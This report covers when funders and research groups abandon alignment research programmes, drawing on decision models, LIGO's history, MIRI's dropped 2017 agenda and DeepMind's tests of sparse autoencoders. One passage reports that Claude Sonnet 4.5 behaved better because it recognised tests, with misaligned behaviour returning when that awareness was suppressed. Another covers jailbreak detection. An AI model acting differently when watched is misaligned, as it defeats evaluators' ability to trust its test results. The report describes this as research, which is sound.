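If people judge their own projects too kindly once the results are in, they could decide beforehand what results would make them stop. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to bad news. Three worked best: making failure less threatening, judging people on how they decided instead of how things turned out, and setting a minimum target that would lead to a change of policy if missed. The minimum target is close to a kill criterion.

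The support for these remedies is thin. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, which failed even after the researchers strengthened the treatment. That attempt concerned accountability, so the catalogue lists no repeat test of the finding about minimum targets. The evidence for targets is less encouraging in work on product launches, where managers who set their own stopping rule in advance got little benefit from it, apparently because they found it hard to define a good rule for a complicated decision. They also interpreted new information in a way that made the product look more successful than it was. A rule from an outside source did more to reduce both problems.

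Another remedy is to have one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it. Dividing the roles is difficult in alignment theory because the field has so few experts, but a funder can at least make sure that the person who approved the grant does not decide alone whether the project continues.

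Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decision-making, popularised the term "kill criteria" in her book *Quit* (2022). She recommends that each criterion name a state and a date, and that the project stop if it has not reached that state by that date. An example is "If the LLC method does not beat the loss curve by 1 December, we will stop using it for forecasting." Christiano's forecast for ARC gives only a date, and Winer's red flag gives only a state.

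One of Duke's examples is the turnaround time on Mount Everest, an hour fixed in advance at which climbers must head down wherever they are. In 1996 three climbers turned back because they would not reach the summit in time, and survived. Several who carried on died. We can see from the story why someone might want such a rule, but not how many climbers turn back who would have reached the top and returned safely. Duke relies largely on cases like this one and on research into the bias. No one seems to have run a trial that gave some research groups states and dates for stopping, gave others none, and compared what the groups had achieved years later.

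### What the gate is worth in the example bet

Even an unbiased funder has to decide when a missed milestone justifies stopping. The answer depends on V, the value of success in millions of dollars. The example bet costs 2 million dollars a year for three years. We assume that a viable programme produces V if it runs to the end and a dead one produces nothing.

Without a gate, the funder pays 6 million for a 10% chance of V. The bet is worth starting if

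0.1 × V > 6, so V > 60.

With a gate that stops the programme on a miss, the funder always pays for the first year but pays the other 4 million only if the programme reaches the milestone. By the earlier calculation that happens 35% of the time. The expected cost falls to 2 + 0.35 × 4 = 3.4 million. The chance of success also falls, because a fifth of viable programmes miss the milestone. The bet is now worth starting if

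0.1 × 0.8 × V > 3.4, so V > 42.5.

After a miss, the estimate that the programme is viable is 0.02/0.65, or about 3%, and finishing would cost 4 million. Continuing is still worthwhile if

(0.02/0.65) × V > 4, so V > 130.

A bet with a V of 50 is therefore worth making only with the gate. If V is 1,000, stopping on every miss saves 2.6 million dollars on average but gives up a 2% chance of 1,000 million, which is worth 20 million. The milestone is too noisy to justify stopping something so valuable. The funder should still hold the gate, since the result may show what needs to change, but should not promise to stop on a miss.

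With a better milestone, a miss would justify stopping programmes of higher value. If only 5% of viable programmes missed the milestone, instead of 20%, and dead programmes missed it as often as before, continuing after a miss would be worthwhile only if V were above about 500.

These thresholds accept any return greater than the cost. A funder whose other grants produce five dollars of value for each dollar spent should require the same return here, which raises the threshold after a miss from 130 to 650. This matters in AI safety, where people can argue for an enormous V. Someone who values success at 10 billion dollars could justify spending another 4 million even after four independent misses, when the chance of viability is below 0.1%. But supporters of any rival bet can make the same argument, and there isn't enough money to fund every bet.

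### Weitzman's rule for deciding what to try

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out how to compare such rivals in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined a searcher facing a row of closed boxes. Opening a box costs money and reveals a prize, and the searcher can stop at any time but keeps only the best prize. Each box has a reservation value, z, at which opening it would be exactly break-even for someone who already held a prize worth z:

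cost of opening = expected amount by which the new prize exceeds z.

Weitzman proved that the searcher should open the box with the highest z first, then the next highest, and stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the z of every unopened box.

For a project that yields V with probability p and otherwise nothing, z = V − cost/p. Suppose the example bet, without its gate, has a V of 100. Its z is 100 − 6/0.1 = 40. A more conventional project also costs 6 million and has a 50% chance of producing a method worth 30, so its z is 30 − 6/0.5 = 18. On its own, the conventional project looks better, with an expected gain of 9 million against 4 million for the bet. Under Weitzman's rule, the funder should still try the bet first because its z is higher. If the bet succeeds, the funder doesn't need the other project, and if it fails, the other project is still available. Trying the bet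 first gives an expected gain of 12.1 million, while the reverse order gives 11.5 million. If the funder had already tried the conventional project and it had worked, the bet would still be worth trying, because 30 is less than the bet's z of 40. If the funder already had a method worth 45, it should stop searching.

The rule supports starting with long shots, but several of its assumptions fit foundational research badly. In Weitzman's model only the best prize counts, whereas theories can be useful together. Resolution's founders, for example, hope to combine SLT with scalable oversight, and either might be worth little alone. The boxes in the model are also independent, whereas ARC and SLT would both suffer if trained networks had no structure that people can describe compactly. A failure in one programme ought therefore to lower the estimate for the other.

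Weitzman's searcher can return to an unopened box at any time for the original price, but a group of five specialists that disbands may never re-form. The searcher also knows the odds for every box, while a funder of alignment theory has to guess them. In the comparison above, if the bet's chance of success were 6% instead of 10%, its z would drop from 40 to 0 and it would no longer be worth trying.

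### Roberts and Weitzman's rule for staged projects

In the box model, the sponsor learns everything about a project at once. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), by Kevin Roberts and Weitzman, models projects that the sponsor learns about gradually. The sponsor pays for one stage at a time, learns something about the final benefit from each, collects that benefit only at the end, and may stop at any time. It should pay for the next stage if the option to continue or stop afterwards is worth more than the stage costs. So it can be right to start a project whose expected benefit is lower than its full cost.

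The example bet with a V of 50 is such a project. Committing to all three years would cost 6 million for an expected return of 5 million. But the first year costs only 2 million and has a 35% chance of reaching the milestone. If it does, a further 4 million would fund a 23% chance of producing 50 million, which is worth about 11.4 million, for a net gain of 7.4 million. A 35% chance of that gain is worth 2.6 million, which is more than the first year costs, so the first year is worth funding.

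The same reasoning shows when "we have come too far to stop now" is a sound argument. The funder should ignore money already spent but take into account that less remains to be spent. Suppose the programme misses its milestone, the funder pays for a second year anyway, and that year produces no evidence for or against viability. The chance of viability is still 3%, but finishing now costs only 2 million, so V has to exceed only 65. This holds only if the project really is one year from the end, and theoretical programmes seldom have a known end. If researchers say every year that they need two more years, the remaining cost never falls, and neither does the threshold for V.

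Staging helps most when the difficult part comes first. Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's research laboratory X, compares a hard project to teaching a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Teams like to build the pedestal first because they know how. Suppose a programme needs both a theoretical result and an engineering result, and stops if the first one it attempts fails. The theory costs 1 million and has a 50% chance of working, while the engineering costs 5 million and has an 80% chance. Starting with the theory costs 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 million on average, compared with 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8 million for starting with the engineering. Timaeus's early work on making its estimator run on larger models was partly a pedestal, although the group could hardly have tested the theory on a large model without it.

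Roberts and Weitzman also assume that the sponsor knows roughly how much it will learn from each stage. In theoretical research, this is often the least certain quantity. A year of work may produce a decisive counterexample or nothing anyone can interpret, and a stop-or-continue review after an uninformative year adds administrative work without helping the sponsor decide.

### How long a time-box should be

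A time-box should therefore depend on when evidence is likely to arrive. Suppose that a viable programme that has not yet reached the milestone has the same chance of reaching it each month. If 80% of viable programmes reach it within a year, as in the example bet, the average wait is about seven and a half months. Dead programmes reach it more slowly, 30% of them within a year. The table compares different deadlines. The funder stops if the programme has not reached the milestone by the deadline, and otherwise pays for all three years. The last three columns give the expected gain in millions of dollars.

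| Time-box | Viable programmes stopped | Dead programmes stopped | V = 50 | V = 100 | V = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 45% | 84% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 12 months | 20% | 70% | 0.6 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| 18 months | 9% | 59% | 0.2 | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| 24 months | 4% | 49% | −0.3 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
| None | 0% | 0% | −1.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |

The best of these time limits is 6 months when V is 50, 18 months when it is 100, and 24 months when it is 200. A longer limit protects more of the viable programmes, but it also gives unviable ones more time to reach the milestone by luck or skill. When V is 100, the exact length hardly matters, since 12 months does almost as well as 18. A funder with a modest bet loses more by having no limit than by choosing a slightly wrong one.

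To estimate the wait, the funder can ask the team to assume that its approach is right and give the dates by which it would be 50% and 80% sure of having the result. In this example, those dates are at about five and twelve months. Using the 50% date as the deadline would stop half of all viable programmes, though teams naturally offer it because it feels like the expected date. The funder also needs to check the dates against the team's record. A group that has missed its dates as Timaeus did should probably add at least half a year to its estimate.

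The assumption of a constant monthly chance makes short time limits look better than they are. New members of a theory group may need months to learn the mathematics before they can produce anything. If no evidence could appear in the first six months, a six-month limit would stop every programme, viable or not. The milestone's time limit should start when a result first becomes possible, and a smaller target, such as a written description of the test, can cover the time before that. Discounting for short timelines, which the table also leaves out, would favour earlier limits.

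### Extensions and reviews

When the time runs out, the team will usually ask for more, often with good reasons. In the example bet, a six-month extension after a miss at month twelve costs 1 million dollars. If the programme then reaches the milestone, the funder pays another 3 million to finish the programme. On the same assumptions about monthly chances, this is worthwhile if V exceeds about 90, whereas paying for the remaining two years outright is worthwhile only if V exceeds about 130. So when V is between 90 and 130, the best response to a miss is a short extension with a second gate.

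The case for an extension gets weaker with each miss. After another miss, at month eighteen, the chance of viability has fallen to about 1.7%, and a second six-month extension requires a V of about 145. In practice extensions often become easier to get, because everyone has grown used to them and the result always seems close. The funder can counter this by requiring more of the team at each request. At a minimum, the team should show that it has learned something a sceptic would accept as new since the time-box began, and name the result it will produce by the end of the extension. Needing more time is not enough, because that was already true at the start. The forecasting target described earlier addresses this by fixing its one extension, and the condition for it, in advance.

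An automatic stop is suitable when nearly every viable programme would reach the milestone, the bet has modest value, and the team can easily move to other work. Most foundational bets meet only some of these conditions. A miss should lead to a review instead if V is above the threshold for continuing, if stopping would disperse people the field could not replace, or if the test broke down. For example, if an outside judge delivers the test networks four months late, the miss is not evidence about the theory. A near miss also deserves a review. If the target is 60% of jumps and the method forecasts 58%, the evidence is almost the same as if it had passed.

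But a review brings back the problem the rule was supposed to solve, because people who want to continue can usually find a reason. The funder can reduce this risk by stopping the programme unless the reviewers vote to continue, and by having them write down which exception applies before they discuss the programme's merits. If the same team qualifies for an exception at three gates in a row, the gates are having no effect. Some funders deliberately tolerate early failure, but they too need to decide when the early period ends.

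### A search that took four decades

Supporters of a struggling programme often cite discoveries that came after decades of failure, such as the detection of gravitational waves. These are faint stretchings of space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1972 the physicist Rainer Weiss worked out how to look for them with laser beams in long perpendicular arms. The American observatory LIGO, which grew out of such designs, searched from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. After an upgrade, it detected its first wave on 14 September 2015.

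A rule to stop LIGO if it had detected no gravitational waves by 2010 would have wrongly ended the project. The rule would also have been badly chosen, because the lack of a detection was only weak evidence against the approach. In 2010, LIGO and its European partner Virgo estimated that the original detectors would detect a merger of two neutron stars, a leading candidate source, about once in fifty years. Two years of good data therefore had about a 4% chance of containing one. Someone who gave the approach a 50% chance of working should have lowered that only to 49% after finding nothing. The planned upgrade aimed to make the detectors ten times as sensitive, so that they could detect mergers ten times as far away and cover a thousand times the volume of space. Physicists expected this to produce dozens of detections a year, though they thought that figure might be a hundred times too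 high. The milestone that could have revealed a real failure was design sensitivity, which the original detectors had reached by 2005.

The same field also had a false kill. In 1989 German and British physicists, who had built prototypes for more than a decade, proposed a detector with arms 3 kilometres long, not much shorter than LIGO's 4. They could not get the money, so they built one with 600-metre arms. LIGO later showed that the larger design could have worked. But the group stayed together and LIGO's upgrade used its techniques, so the decision did less harm than disbanding the team would have.

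The search for gravitational waves also included a programme that failed, which far fewer people remember. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium cylinders in his laboratories had detected the waves. Other groups built similar detectors in the early 1970s and found nothing. Physicists kept improving the cylinders, cooling them close to absolute zero, and some ran into the 2010s without an accepted detection. In 2005, physicists had worked for decades on both the cylinders and laser interferometers, and neither method had produced an accepted detection.

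A funder needs to know how often programmes succeed after a long period without results. People who cite LIGO show only that some do. Suppose 100 programmes begin, 10 of which will eventually succeed, and 5 of those 10 go ten years without a result. After ten years, 95 programmes are still waiting, and 5 of them will succeed. Each of those 5 could later be cited as LIGO is, but a programme picked at random from the 95 has about a 5% chance of success, about half what it was at the start.

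LIGO's funders could do better than that average because they knew from physics how the number of waves they should detect depended on sensitivity. Foundational alignment research has no such relation yet. ARC can measure how far its estimates beat sampling on random networks, and Timaeus could measure how large a model its tools would run on, but nobody knows how much either number has to improve before an AI system becomes safer.

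## What happened when alignment agendas were stopped or redirected

Few alignment groups have publicly explained why they gave up a line of research. Two exceptions are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team. MIRI's leaders came to believe over several years that their work was going too slowly. DeepMind's team found that a much simpler tool outperformed the one it preferred.

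### MIRI's undisclosed research

In 2017 MIRI started a new programme alongside its older mathematical work on how an intelligent agent should reason and decide. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, described the programme's aims in his *2018 Update*. The most ambitious was to develop an alternative to gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights used to train modern AI, that would be transparent from the start. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into software.

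Soares said progress would consist of "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but does not confuse students today, because later mathematicians worked out clear concepts. Such progress is valuable but hard to measure. Soares acknowledged that people would have to judge it mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He added that many at MIRI had their own models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. A dated list of those feats would have been a set of milestones. He also wrote that none of these people expected the research to "die soon".

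MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) publicly forecast progress in each research area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and graded the forecasts for earlier years. This is more than most groups do. But MIRI graded itself, no decision depended on the grades, and the scores excluded work MIRI did not expect to publish soon, which would have included most of the new programme.

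The grades also show that merging categories can make forecasts look more accurate. MIRI's forecasts for 2016 in three areas were wrong by 3, 2 and 1 points. When MIRI merged the three areas into one category, the forecast became 3 and the grade 4, so the error fell to 1 point. MIRI pointed this out itself and explained that the original errors had been in opposite directions.

In a May 2019 review, MIRI called 2018 "a great year". That December, it told donors it had added eight research staff in two years and hoped to raise another million dollars. Around the same time, it described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares as saying the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

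Soares's reason was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AI might match human abilities and how hard he thought alignment was. He did not cite a failed experiment or a disproved conjecture. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and after nearly four years MIRI had no evidence that could settle the question. The cause matters to a funder because a different team might fix poor execution and a hard subject might only need more time, while a flawed theory is a reason to drop the idea.

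The pandemic may have affected the timing. In 2020 many of the researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside, where they reported getting faster feedback, running more experiments on the questions they disagreed about, and changing direction more often. MIRI described the move away from the 2017 programme as the largest of those changes. So the decision seems to have come from people checking their work more often rather than from a scheduled review.

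Some MIRI staff left, some tried to rescue the failed programme, and others looked for new ideas. MIRI continued its older mathematical work, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, only part of it on the failed programme. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because it had no firm plans to present to donors. MIRI wrote in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was looking for approaches with better odds of solving alignment, so it was still pursuing its agenda after giving up one method.

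### Why MIRI put policy ahead of research

MIRI changed the agenda itself about three years later. After looking for better plans in 2021 and 2022, it decided in 2023 to prioritize policy and public communication over research, and it announced the decision in its January 2024 strategy update. The new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In May 2024 MIRI stated this aim more bluntly as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

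MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for its shift toward policy work. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. It became more hopeful because, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan that it knew of.

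In terms of Weitzman's boxes, MIRI had found another box that looked better. A kill criterion for the research could not have revealed this, because it would have applied only to that research. A regular gate could have, if MIRI had used it to compare the programme with the alternatives as well as with the programme's targets.

In a note to the update, one staff member disagreed with the choice, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that technical work on safety standards would do more than appeals to the public. A commenter predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical work.

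MIRI's history suggests that it is willing to change direction. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment instead. It changed its main focus again around 2006, in 2013 and in 2017. If MIRI stayed with the 2017 programme too long, a lack of early evidence is at least as likely an explanation as stubbornness.

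### A simple probe against sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that are hard for people to interpret. An SAE is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as a question mark or a mention of violence.

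Researchers judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activations. This was easy to measure, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE would help people understand a model. The team later wrote that it learned little either way in its first six months of using this measure.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a more practical test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help expose a deceptive AI system, they should already be useful for something. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

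The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of all the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The SAE probes worked the same way but used only one or a few SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn quirks of its training examples.

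Using Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, the researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. They then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 from different sources, which included jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the probability that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

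The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar ones, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see whether the SAE was losing information. Using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of about one in 1,000.

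The SAEs had a fair chance. When the first results were disappointing, the researchers trained them further on chatbot conversations, which closed about half the gap. If anything, the comparison slightly favoured the linear probe. The researchers had used the SAE features to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they removed this clue before the final test. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks.

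Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough on its own to change direction, because harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could lose. If a good tool had a 50% chance of winning such a test and a poor one had a 10% chance, one loss would lower the probability that SAEs were a good tool from 50% to 36%, and four independent losses would lower it to 9%. Smith and colleagues reasoned in much this way, and cited other poor results in probing, in making models forget information and in steering their behaviour.

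In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of those results. They found that simple methods could match SAEs even where SAEs had first seemed to help, such as in spotting poor data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who heads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies, so the losses were not fully independent and the estimate should not have fallen as far as 9%.

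The team lowered the priority of research on improving SAEs. It kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said it could imagine returning to the research.

### How a proxy task works as a gate

In December 2025 the team also changed its wider aim, announcing in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer sought to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda considered the most ambitious version of that effort "probably dead". The team now wanted each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and the proxy task is an objective test, on a present-day model, of progress towards that goal.

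The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but this was because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, from the model's activations to make it less aware of being tested, the misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. The North Star was to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task was to achieve this in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers made the best steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

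Researchers can use a proxy task to decide at several points whether to stop a project. Before starting, they ask whether success on the task would make them more confident of reaching the North Star, and look for another task if not. They then try the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt or training a linear probe. A complicated method is worth developing only if these fail, and it has to outperform them.

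Researchers may not know the right task when they start exploring. DeepMind suggests that they follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then find an objective test of what they think they have learned. If they cannot find one, they should drop the project or extend it once for a fixed time. DeepMind also recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

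One project compared a reasoning model, which works through problems at length, with the simpler model it was trained from. The researchers noticed that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. They suspected that the simpler model could also backtrack but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the simpler model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

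This procedure provides a baseline, a date and a decision, but it is looser than the kill criteria described earlier. It sets no general threshold, and the outside colleague only gives advice. It also lets researchers choose the proxy task after they have their insight, so they can look for a task that favors it.

A two-week limit would also be far too short for most theoretical research. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would stop almost 90% of viable programmes under the assumptions behind the example bet. DeepMind accepts that slower fields need longer limits, and says a team can drop one approach after two weeks and try another on the same problem.

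Even in interpretability, the limit could end projects that are worth continuing. DeepMind describes a project at Anthropic that spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" without a clear goal. The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant persona, which gave them objective tasks to work on. DeepMind thinks this group could reasonably explore for longer because it had early access to new models and unusually good judgment. That may be true, but an exception for good judgment could be hard to apply because many researchers believe theirs is unusually good.

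### The dispute over full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as his personal opinion. Gao argued that full understanding can settle questions that behaviour cannot, such as whether a model that acts well is secretly scheming. He compared it to finding a fault with a debugger, which shows each step a program takes, instead of guessing from the program's output. He also argued that future AI may be very different from today's, and that people who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working.

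Gao agreed with DeepMind that a field needs good feedback, but thought ambitious work already had it. For example, researchers can switch off every part of a network except those that supposedly explain a behaviour, then check whether the behaviour remains. Gao wrote that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually make them harder.

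As evidence of progress, Gao compared his group's work with a well-known result from 2022. In that work, researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and left other parts of the network out of the explanation entirely. Gao's group could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, his group had trained new networks to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers had studied an existing one. Gao thought it should be possible to extend the method to existing networks.

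A commenter replied that no person could hold every detail of a large AI system in mind, and that answering even one question perfectly would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped that heuristic arguments like ARC's would give more robust answers than pragmatic methods, but was now less optimistic. One obstacle is that networks often compensate when researchers switch off a part. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue as part of a wider range of research approaches.

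Others objected to the way DeepMind chose its projects. In the comments on the DeepMind announcement, Richard Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful. He said Newton and Darwin could not have explained how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March results, replied by defending incremental work. DeepMind had already conceded that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and that its team disagreed about how much of it to do. But it thought such research was already too popular, because many researchers enjoy it most.

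A proxy task may also replace the goal. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that admit they are about to lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic programme but treats this as its main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that a group cannot pursue both understanding and a practical score, because it will end up prioritising the score.

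Research in 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This supports DeepMind's decision about SAEs but has little bearing on Gao's method, which does not depend on them. In SAEs' favor, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used SAE features to defend models against jailbreaks, but deliberately ignored the features' written descriptions because automatic descriptions are still unreliable. The result is therefore a practical success for SAEs, but it does little to show that they help researchers understand models.

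The evidence on SAEs may change, since researchers have begun to examine the standard tests, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). ARC's work on AlgZoo is sobering for ambitious interpretability. Gao hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, which had more than 100 million parameters, but ARC could not fully explain a trained network with 432 parameters. SLT, which Gao also considers promising, had mixed results in the reward-model trial.

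### Private judgment and a public baseline

Both groups gave up a method first and the wider aim later. MIRI took nearly four years to give up its method and about three more to change its aim. DeepMind gave up SAEs after little more than a year and changed its aim eight months later. The baseline may not fully explain the difference, because the work also differed. DeepMind could test existing models quickly, whereas MIRI wanted to invent an alternative to gradient descent and was not trying to match its speed or efficiency, so MIRI had no obvious competing method to compare its own with. It could still have set a mathematical target and asked an outsider to judge the work in confidence.

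Neither group seems to have fixed a kill criterion in advance. DeepMind's researchers chose a fair test and made a prediction, but found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much the result should change their minds. They would have found it easier to agree on this before they knew the result.

The baseline made the decision easier for others to check. Anyone can repeat the DeepMind test, argue that harmful intent was the wrong task, or build a better SAE. DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of SAEs, three weeks after announcing its change of direction. Outsiders may therefore find out if the decision was a false kill. MIRI, by contrast, kept its technical work private, so outsiders can't check its judgment or take up the research.

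Two cases cannot show whether either group stopped too early or too late, since nobody knows what the abandoned work would have produced. They also cannot show how often groups stop when they should, because we know about these two only because they made a decision and wrote about it. Groups usually make no such announcement when a programme fades away or continues long after it should have ended. Even the end of Timaeus as a separate organisation was announced as a merger.

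The people who made the decisions also wrote the two accounts of them. Both accounts admit mistakes, which makes them more believable, but each also supports what its writers wanted to do next. For example, DeepMind's description of its slow progress in 2024 is part of its argument for proxy tasks. The researchers who left MIRI in 2020 might explain the failure differently from its leaders, and so might donors who had given money a year earlier because MIRI was growing.

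## How funders release money in stages

MIRI's donors had only its own account of how its private research was going. Funders of theory often depend on accounts like this, which can be too hopeful even when nobody means to mislead, because a research group needs the next payment and can honestly describe a mediocre year in terms of what it learned. Funders protect themselves by releasing money in stages and making each payment depend on a review of what the last one produced.

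Protecting a grant from being ended by one bad year also affects which work the group chooses. Without that protection, the group has good reason to choose work that can't go badly within a year. A theory group can nearly always prove another theorem of a familiar kind or run an existing tool on a larger model. The funder then sees steady results even though the group has stopped attempting the difficult part of the problem.

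### Why early failure has to be affordable

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out how to pay someone to take such risks. Its model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance nobody knows. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the conventional one.

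Suppose the conventional method succeeds 60% of the time. The new method has a 45% chance of being sound, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never does. Using the conventional method twice gives 1.2 successes on average. A researcher who tries the new method first, and goes back to the old one if it fails, can expect

0.45 + 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23,

so the new method is worth trying. Now suppose the funder ends the grant after a failure in the first period. The conventional method gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 successes, and the new one gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The threat has made the conventional method the better choice, even for a researcher who cares only about results.

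In Manso's model, the funder cannot see which method the researcher used. Early success is more common with the conventional method, so the best contract pays nothing for it and rewards later success instead. The contract may even pay for an early failure. In the example, a first-period failure is 1.375 times as likely under the new method as under the conventional one (0.55/0.40), while two successes in a row are only 1.25 times as likely (0.45/0.36). The failure is therefore better evidence that the researcher tried the new method. Paying for failure alone would encourage people to do nothing, so the contract also needs a large reward for later success.

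The funder has to commit to this in advance. Manso proved that when the aim is exploration, no series of short contracts can reproduce the best long one, and that in some cases short contracts cannot produce exploration at all. The threat of ending the grant discourages idleness but also encourages low-risk work. Theorists who could earn more at an AI company are probably more tempted by low-risk topics than by idleness, which is a reason for the funder to be patient.

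A funder of alignment theory has an advantage over the funder in the model because it can read drafts and ask whether the group attempted the hard problem. It can also choose a milestone that low-risk work would not reach, such as ARC's toy examples of structure in trained networks, though the group may still push for a low-risk milestone when negotiating. The funder can tolerate failure without funding a failed method indefinitely, by stopping the method at a gate and continuing to pay the people who tried it. Manso's researcher likewise drops the new method as soon as it fails and keeps the job.

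### An experiment with a lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended the business district and described a recipe that sold well there. The school was the best location but needed a very different recipe, so people who tried new locations were likely to earn less at first than if they had followed the letter.

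The researchers randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. In the last two schemes in the table, the experiment ended after ten periods for anyone whose profits had not reached 800 francs, the experiment's currency.

| Pay | Choices of a new location, first ten periods | At the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods only | 82% | 80% |
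| The same, with the threat of an early end | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment of $2.50 if it happened | 59% | 65% |

People did best when failure in the first half didn't reduce their pay and they were paid for their profits in the second. The threat of early termination removed most of that advantage. People on a fixed wage had no reason to avoid risk, but they were less systematic, and only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for later profits.

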